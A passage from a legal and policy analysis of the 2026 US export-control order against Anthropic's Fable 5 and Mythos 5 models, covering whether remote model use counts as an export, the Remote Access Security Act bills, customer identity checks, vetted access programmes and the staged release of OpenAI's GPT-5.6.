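A separate order for each model would have worked better than one order for both. For Fable 5, the government could have required a temporary restriction on all users, whatever their nationality, without removing the whole model. Anthropic could already pass requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent all programming requests there until the repair was ready. That would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. For Mythos 5, the government could have required approval for each new partner and let approved partners keep their access, which is close to what Lutnick arranged two weeks later.

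Either order would also have needed better evidence, and would have been much easier to defend if it had answered the questions raised by House members. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked who had done the testing, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to repair the fault, what would end the restriction and who would decide.

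Such a process would not have to delay an emergency order. Officials might worry that it would, and waiting a month for a hearing would be reckless if someone found a jailbreak that opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities to hundreds of millions of people. The government could instead act within hours and have to justify the order soon afterwards. The order could expire after, say, fourteen days unless CAISI showed that the fault gave users something they could not get elsewhere. The developer would see the evidence at the start, in a classified briefing if necessary, and could appeal.

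The June order had none of this. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review, as it does with licence applications, and that the rules did not require it to do so. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Similarly, he had written on June 26 that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

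*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Trump's executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary system under which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. When asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. That threat may encourage developers to cooperate before a release. It may also discourage them from inviting outsiders to test their models afterwards, since one report from a friendly company led to a shutdown and nobody has published how serious a fault must be to cause another.

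## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

The June order relied on the legal claim that letting a foreigner use a model means exporting it, and no court had examined that claim. When a customer in Toronto sends a prompt, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only text comes back. BIS can demand a licence for that exchange only if something in it counts as an export.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, particular dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Under the current rules, sending weights abroad is an export, and sending some answers abroad probably is too. Ordinary use of a model probably isn't, but a bill that has passed the House would let BIS control such use as well.

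### Sending an item and releasing it

Under the EAR, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a deemed export). A court would therefore ask whether the model left the United States when the engineer in Toronto used it or, if a Canadian engineer used it while visiting Seattle, whether the provider released technology or source code to her.

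"Technology" means information that people need to develop, produce or use something. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it. Object code is the translated version that a computer runs, which people can barely understand. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so a company may give it to a foreign employee in California without a licence, although sending the same file to Canada is still an export.

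BIS commented in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a "release," as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Chatting with Fable 5 similarly reveals little about how it is built, because the user sees neither its weights nor its source code.

Lutnick's letter used both definitions, covering the "sending or taking" of the models abroad and their release to foreigners. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use, and infers from the shutdown alone that Anthropic thought it did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), however, reads the letter as treating API access as a release. That reading fits later events better, because on June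 26 Lutnick exempted foreign employees of selected American organisations, who wanted to use Mythos 5 and did not need its weights.

### The weights

The weights are the easiest of the three to fit into export law, as BIS's 2025 entry for them showed. The best objection to relying on them is that a control on weights would not cover ordinary customers, who use the model through an API and never receive the file.

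The Commerce Department could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because a customer can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument with the rule on object code. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code. If anything, the comparison favors the government, since distillation yields only an approximation of the model.

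The EAR sometimes treat handing over a password as an export, but that doesn't help the government show that providing an API key is one, because the key lets its holder use the service but not read the model's weights. Under the 2016 rule, a company may keep controlled technology on a foreign server without exporting it if it uses strong end-to-end encryption and does not deliberately store the data in an arms-embargoed country. The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the data, such as a decryption key.

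The object-code rule also creates a problem for controls on the weights themselves. Weights look rather like object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. If they are object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is not a deemed export. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by classifying weights as technology under ECCN 4E091, where the E stood for technology. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay also treat them as technology, and BIS would presumably do so again. But BIS deleted the entry in November, leaving employers with no entry on the control list that settles whether weights are technology or object code.

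### Answers that contain controlled technology

A model's answer leaves the provider's servers, so whether export rules apply depends on whether its content is controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers some answers. The EAR define technology by what the information can be used for, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) take the same approach to technical data about weapons.

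The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, a non-profit, worked with a specialist in classifying arms data to ask publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute used plain questions and no jailbreaks, so a determined user would probably get more. It did not build anything to check that the answers worked. It also keeps the categories secret, which is sensible but prevents others from repeating the test.

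If such an answer reaches a user in China, somebody has exported it, and it can't be the user, who is the recipient. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending. Just Security concludes that for a closed model, the exporter is most plausibly the developer, which decides who gets an account and what the model refuses. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could owe a penalty even if the user tricked the model.

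Much of the information in a model comes from public text, and the EAR do not control published information. An answer that repeats a textbook is therefore exempt, but Just Security gives good reasons why some answers would not be. A model can combine scattered facts into an unpublished design, and a private reply to one customer is not a publication, even when anyone can open an account. The ITAR's exemption is also narrower than the EAR's, because it covers only information available through certain channels, such as libraries and bookshops.

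How much this theory covers depends partly on how the rules define controlled information. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, uses the word "necessary" for information needed to develop, produce or use an item. As Mayer Brown points out, the EAR use "required" instead, and they define it narrowly as the part of the information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. A general explanation of radar is therefore not controlled, but the detail that takes a radar past a listed limit may need a licence. For hacking, the need for a licence also depends on the recipient. The control list covers some technology for building intrusion tools but exempts reports of flaws to the people responsible for fixing them, so a description of a flaw could need a licence if it is sent to an attacker but not if it is sent to the software's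 maker.

The best objection is that no provider could apply these rules to every answer. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled. Whether it can be shared also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. In Just Security's example, the same technical data might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, raise deemed-export questions for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. If a provider refused every doubtful request, its model would be much less useful to engineers and researchers, who could switch to a Chinese model.

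The theory also does not support a ban on a whole model. Lutnick's letter named two models, but it did not name any category of answer or identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with any controlled item. Rozenshtein explains that a blanket ban would also need the factual claim that the provider's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters were too weak. Even if the officials were right, the models had not yet produced the answers they feared, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

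Controlling outputs makes more sense for a short list of subjects. Just Security recommends that the State and Commerce Departments set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, and consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. Inside the laboratories, where foreign staff may use unreleased models with few safeguards, companies could adopt the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors use, which combine logs, staff screening and training. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, identifying the user, because an employer knows who its staff are.

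### The running model

BIS's opinions are the main obstacle to treating the use of a model as an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reviews three of them, including those from 2009 and 2011. In 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of the data its customers produce and send abroad. In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians with access to customers' controlled data on its network.

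Of the three opinions, the 2014 one covers the situation most like using a model through a chat window. It concerned programs that customers use over the internet without downloading them, and BIS wrote that in such a case "there is no export of software". Companies have relied on the three opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Anthropic's models.

The government's best argument is that BIS was not thinking of anything like Mythos 5 in 2014. A hostile user gains very little from an online accounting program, but using a hacking model remotely gives him most of what he would want from owning it. Latham & Watkins notes that the opinions depend on their particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. BIS can also change its interpretation.

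That argument is strong as a case for changing the law but weaker as an interpretation of the current law. ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers, and the danger of a service does not affect whether anybody sent an item abroad or released technology. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended the practice of federal courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. BIS would therefore have to persuade a judge that its new reading was the better one, even though it would contradict three of the agency's own opinions.

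Congress has acted as if BIS lacks the power to control remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS does not consider cloud services to be exports. The bill's Senate sponsors gave a similar reason for introducing it, saying that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This is not conclusive, since Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. But BIS was cautious too. Its November rule on remote computing requires a licence for sending chips to certain data centres, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export.

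Anthropic could also have invoked section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. The exemption seems to me a weak fit, because nobody outside Anthropic could obtain the software or pass it on.

The claim that Fable 5 was published is also hard to reconcile with the main defence, because it implies that the public received the model, while the argument about release depends on the public having received only its answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so that model was not published under any reading of the term.

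### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR and a clause of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). Section 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of such a risk some factual basis. The ECRA clause allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Both provisions apply to exports, so neither can make remote use of a model an export if it isn't one already.

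The government had used is-informed letters before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order extends laws on the transfer of technology to the "mere usage" of a model.

A different section, 744.6, would have suited a narrower order. It restricts what Americans may do to support military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and a few other countries. It covers services as well as goods, so it can apply even when nothing counts as an export. BIS could have used it to forbid Anthropic from serving those bodies, but not to stop it from serving a hospital in London. Mayer Brown does not list Section 744.6 among the letter's grounds.

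Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary entry in 0Y521, a category on the control list for items BIS has not yet classified. BIS used that category in 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. Every developer could see from a published entry which models concern the government, which they could not see from the June letter. The entry would not settle whether using a listed model over the internet is an export.

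### Sanctions law

Economic sanctions cover services more clearly than export controls do. Once the president has declared an emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him restrict transactions in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most sanctions, already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia. Treasury would not have to show that a model had left the country to restrict remote use of it.

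But the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. ECRA has no such exemption. Whether a model's answers qualify is unsettled. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, OFAC's exemption covers materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. That favours the government, though a court might hesitate to protect a printed essay but not the same essay written on request.

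According to the essay, Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology, is a poor basis because its purpose was to control imports. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Sanctions could work against a named company that had copied a model or hired hackers, but they would be a strange way to recall a product from every foreigner. Sanctions do cover services, but the government could not simply extend that coverage to the EAR, because the EAR rest on a different statute.

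### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for litigation lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it could not regain the ground it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable.

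MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion's best argument was probably that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory powers, because Congress has exempted export licensing from most of the ordinary law on judicial review.

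No judge ruled on these issues. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access. Legion's lawyers confirm this in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

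The government ended the licence requirement without conceding that remote use had never been an export. In a letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the "deemed export" of the models. The next company told that it needs such a licence will face the same uncertainty, and may also find it safer to comply than to sue.

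### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS power over remote access. The House and Senate versions of the Remote Access Security Act would both add remote access to ECRA as a separate activity for which BIS may require licenses and impose penalties, without redefining "export". The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version that December, with two co-sponsors, and the House passed Lawler's bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

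The two texts, which the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) give in full, differ on almost every point that matters for models:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list | Only items on the control list |
| Kind of access | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
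| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Finding by the commerce secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House wording appears to cover AI models, although its sponsors talked mainly about chips. An unpublished American model is subject to the EAR whether or not it has its own entry, so BIS's deletion of 4E091 would not change that. A customer who uses the model through an API accesses it over a network connection. IAPS also reads the bill as covering finished software services, and therefore models.

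Some members may not have realised how broad the House bill was when they voted for it. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave examples such as training models for automated cyberattacks. Those limits and examples match the Senate bill, but the House bill contains none of them and would apply equally to a Canadian.

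The Senate bill does not cover ordinary use of a model, because BIS no longer lists model weights and the bill applies only to infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents servers and runs its own software on them. The standard American definitions distinguish this from software as a service, in which the customer uses the provider's finished program. Chat applications and most API access are software as a service. Even if BIS restored an entry for weights, the bill would not let it require a license for a chat subscription.

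IAPS thinks the Senate bill is too narrow even for its main purpose, because a Chinese company that could not rent servers might train its model on a managed platform that uses the same chips. IAPS therefore proposes adding platform services to the bill, including those that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, while keeping the limit to listed items. IAPS estimates that the chips China reportedly rents could raise the country's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026.

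The natural reading of "operate" in that proposal excludes API calls, because the provider operates a commercial model and the customer only sends it requests. But the chips that run the model are on the control list, and BIS could argue that every API customer uses them. If Congress adopts the wording, it should state whether the term covers calls to someone else's model.

In March, when the Senate bill was in the Banking Committee, Latham & Watkins thought some version of the bill had a fair chance of becoming law. On November 17, ten months after the House vote, Tang reported only that the bill had passed the House.

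### A Chinese firm calling an American API

The Chinese firm described earlier pays for API access to a closed American model and uses it to look for flaws in another country's power grid. In this example, the model runs on chips in Virginia. The table compares the firm's API calls with two other things it might do in the same building.

| | API calls to the closed model | Renting servers to run its own model | Training its own model on a managed platform |
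|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Probably no licence for use as such | No licence in most cases | No licence in most cases |
| House bill | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
| Senate bill | No new power | BIS could require a licence | Probably no new power |
| Senate bill with the IAPS change | Probably no new power | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |

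Under current law, BIS could still act if an answer contained controlled technology, or if it knew that the firm worked for Chinese military intelligence. BIS would first have to discover either fact, and the provider holds the records. For an ordinary commercial customer, BIS would have to rely on the theory behind the June order.

The House bill would let the commerce secretary require the provider to get a licence after finding that foreign use of the model could pose a serious risk. BIS could apply the requirement to this firm, to everyone in China or to every foreigner. But the bill would restrict nothing until BIS acted, and BIS would still have to decide which models to cover and when to grant licences. If the firm used the model through a reseller in Singapore, the provider might not know that it needed a licence. The bill covers "negligent" access, which could put pressure on providers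 to check, but the word describes the access, and the bill does not specify whose negligence counts.

The Senate bill would not cover the API calls. If the firm instead rented servers in Virginia to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the bill would give BIS new power over the rental, because the servers' chips are on the control list. Both the Senate and House bills would close the gap that the November rule left for chips inside the United States. Neither would cover Kimi's weights, because they are published.

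Of the two bills, only the House's would clearly let BIS control the use of models, but it gives the secretary too much discretion. Adding the Senate's country limits and end date would remove much of that problem without excluding models. Neither bill resolves a choice that Hoefer (2026) identifies in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, between restricting any model with a dangerous ability and restricting only models with a significant marginal risk. Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

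The broader test is also easier to apply, since officials need to examine only one model. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so that test could lead to licence requirements for almost all of them. A test of marginal risk would be better, and Congress could write it into the finding that the secretary must make before restricting a model.

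## Checking who uses a model

Under current law, ordinary use of a model over the internet is probably not an export, so the provider mostly decides who may have an account. Since June 2026 federal officials have also had a say over the strongest models, by order in Anthropic's case and by request in OpenAI's. The main ways of controlling use differ in what they check:

| Instrument | Who decides | What they check | Main risk it addresses |
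|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The provider | Who the customer is | Mass false accounts, and banned users who return |
| Ownership ban | The provider | Who controls a company | Companies that a hostile government can compel |
| Vetted access | The provider, sometimes with officials | An applicant's identity, purpose and security | Misuse of the abilities most useful to attackers |
| Government review | Federal officials | The model and its safeguards | Release of a dangerous model by mistake |
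| Keeping a model internal | The developer | Nothing about customers, since there are none | Misuse by customers |

### What banks check

Banks have long had to check who their customers are. Under American "know your customer" rules, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify one person who runs it and everyone who owns at least 25% of it. The bank also checks names against the government's sanctions lists. Once the account is open, it watches for payments that don't fit the customer's business and reports suspicious ones to the Treasury, without telling the customer.

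An AI provider could copy all of this, using classifiers instead of payment monitoring. The monitoring matters at least as much as the identity check, because a passport doesn't show what someone intends to do. The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to end up looking more like fraud prevention than nuclear non-proliferation, with most of the security work happening where people use the models.

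Fraud prevention is a modest standard, though. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Identity checks also create records that can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users.

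Some AI providers already check identity documents. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use certain models through its API, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A limit like that is most useful against copying a model, which can take many accounts. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake ones. If a usable identity cost $50 on the black market, a hacker who needed one account would pay $50, while those operators would pay $1.25 million and have to buy another identity after each ban.

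### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The United States came close to requiring such checks for rented computing. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for cloud companies because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal three years later, under President Biden. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, find out who owned any corporate customers, and keep records of customers' payment methods and internet addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with hacking.

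BIS did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The reporting duty was based on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The rescission did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks.

The proposal would not have covered most use of models, since it concerned customers who run their own software on rented servers. But two of its features would suit a rule on models. It would have extended the duty to resellers, who otherwise hide the real customers from the provider. It would also have let BIS exempt a cloud company from the identity rules if the company ran a good enough programme for detecting abuse, which would have rewarded companies for watching what customers do.

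### Who owns the customer

Checking a company's identity is of limited use if a hostile government has power over the company. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from unsupported regions such as China from using its services, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that the law in these places can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

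Ownership shares can understate foreign control. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia, multiplying the shares gives the group 36% of the software firm, below Anthropic's limit. But the group controls the holding company and, through it, the software firm. A provider that wants to catch companies under foreign control should therefore check who holds a majority stake at each step instead of multiplying the shares. This check would still miss an investor with 45% of the shares and a contract that lets it appoint the board.

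The provider also has few official records to check. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to the government, so it can still be hard to find out who owns a Delaware shell company. A large software company would probably tell the truth about its owners, because its bank and auditors know who they are, but a shell company set up to deceive Anthropic would not.

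Ownership bans fail when the real user is not the customer. A reseller with honest owners passes the check and can sell access to anybody. The activist who worked for a month on stolen API keys would have passed every check in this section, because the keys belonged to legitimate customers. Regardless of where an account holder lives, providers can require resellers to identify their customers and can look for accounts whose use suddenly changes.

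### What happens when the check is wrong

Even an accurate check flags mostly innocent users if very few users are hostile. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 1,000 of them hostile, and its check catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The check would flag 950 hostile accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only 8.7% of the flagged accounts would be hostile. It would also miss 50 hostile accounts.

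In general, if *p* is the hostile share of accounts, *s* the share of hostile accounts that the check catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged account is hostile is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*, as the same check shows when more or fewer of the million accounts are hostile:

| Hostile share of accounts | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent accounts per hostile one |
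|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

If 1 account in 1,000 is hostile, closing every flagged account makes sense only if a hostile account does at least 10.5 times as much harm as closing an innocent one. That may well be true for accounts asking how to make a virus more contagious, but it is unlikely for accounts belonging to the thousands of small software companies that would lose a tool they use every day.

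A better response is to have a person review each of the 10,940 flagged accounts. At fifteen minutes per account, this would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half for one person. If the reviewer judged 95% of the hostile accounts and 99% of the innocent ones correctly, the provider would close about 900 hostile accounts and 100 innocent ones. The reviewer would need different evidence from the original check, because if both rely on the country of the customer's credit card, they will make the same mistakes. Review also becomes expensive for large providers, since one with a billion accounts would need about 1,500 reviewers.

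While it investigates, the provider can refuse the particular request or send it to a weaker model. A wrongly flagged customer then loses one answer but keeps the account. Automatic refusal makes most sense here, because it does little harm to an honest customer and the provider can't take back a dangerous answer.

Hostile users try more than once, but the calculation assumes a single attempt. If each new account has a 5% chance of getting past the check, a user who opens fourteen has about an even chance of getting at least one through. The check therefore needs to make each attempt expensive or link all fourteen accounts to the same person.

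### Vetted access

A provider can also check only the people who ask for the riskiest abilities. Fewer people apply, so the provider can examine each one. An applicant is also more likely to be an attacker than a member of the general public is, which makes the results of a check more reliable.

RUSI traces the practice of checking who uses a model to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with selected partners. Anthropic applied it to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which initially admitted only a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government, according to HSF Kramer. By June the list had grown to about 160 organisations. Anthropic announced one of the expansions on June 2, partly to placate Europeans who had felt excluded.

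OpenAI built a comparable programme with more levels. Claw Times, an online newsletter, describes three in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber:

- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards.
- Verified defenders get a version that refuses less, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works.
- A small group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also help with authorised break-in tests and with confirming that a flaw is exploitable.

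OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7, days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing" (The Machine Herald, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Altman may have been right about Anthropic's motives, but OpenAI evidently found restricting access useful too.

The middle level is the most valuable part of OpenAI's design. A hospital's security team needs a model that will explain a piece of malware without refusing, but it usually doesn't need one that will attack a network. Without the middle level, most defenders would have only the cautious public model, because the less restricted one would be limited to a small group of invited users.

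Those denied access have reason to complain, since they may not know which criteria they failed to meet or how to appeal. RUSI reports that even some researchers who were admitted did not understand what kind of access they had. Independent testers face similar uncertainty because the EU's code of practice requires AI developers to give them "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. RUSI also thinks being a trusted partner may be commercially valuable in itself. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its competitors miss, and those competitors may never learn why Anthropic turned them down.

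But admitting every organisation that deserves access would weaken the protection. Suppose each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider into the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one breach in a year would be 18% for a programme with 20 members and 80% for one with 160. A few unauthorised users got into Mythos in April. Developers should therefore expect breaches, give each partner only the abilities it needs, and keep monitoring partners after admitting them. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) also argues for layered defences, because no safeguard is perfect and the aim should be to make misuse harder. He also points out that vetting makes private companies gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the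 public's.

### Executive Order 14409

The government's process assesses the model first and its users second. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told several departments to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

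Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. This is why RUSI calls the arrangement a preview before the preview. Only officials have the model during that month, so banks and software companies can't use the time to repair flaws unless officials find the flaws and report them. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and coordinate repairs, and it asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. How much the review helps defenders will depend a lot on whether these measures work.

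The order covers only hacking. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at finding software flaws would not meet its definition. The order doesn't mention users' nationality. The Congressional Research Service sees other problems: developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find every risk, and collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives spies another target.

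Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to AI companies at the White House on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials planned to show it only to companies that might take part, so public information about it comes mostly from unnamed attendees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, was told that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the article defines neither condition. Developers are supposed to submit nearly finished models. During the review, they must hold the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

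Smaller developers and makers of open-weight models object that customers may prefer a closed model the government has apparently approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

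Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify, because a company needs to know which models the government wants to see, who will decide and by when. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that the national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries were leading the process together in August, with no single official in charge. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that the process was really "soft compliance", since a company could hardly refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk.

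### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24, twelve days after the order against Anthropic. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected a staggered release, but had not expected to need officials' approval for each customer.

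Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI sent the government names of organisations and the government gave feedback. Neither OpenAI nor the government published any criteria. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or even what kinds of organisation they were.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved the release after further testing. OpenAI was already extending the preview to other countries by then, so officials were apparently not trying to keep the model from people just because they were foreign.

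The thirteen days probably gave defenders little head start. If defenders take six months to repair half the flaws a model can find, thirteen days of exclusive access would prevent at most about 5% of the harm, and only 20 companies had that access. The time was more useful for testing. OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own safeguards, and it planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the launch.

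OpenAI went along with the request, but its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, does not have that interest but reached a similar view, complaining of an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also describe critics' fear that officials could use such a system to favour some companies over others, and an excluded company would have nowhere to appeal.

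Even so, the request did less damage than the June order. OpenAI launched in stages and never had to take a model away from people who were using it. It also restricted Americans and foreigners in the same way, so no one had to work out who was a permanent resident.

### Audits and the three bills

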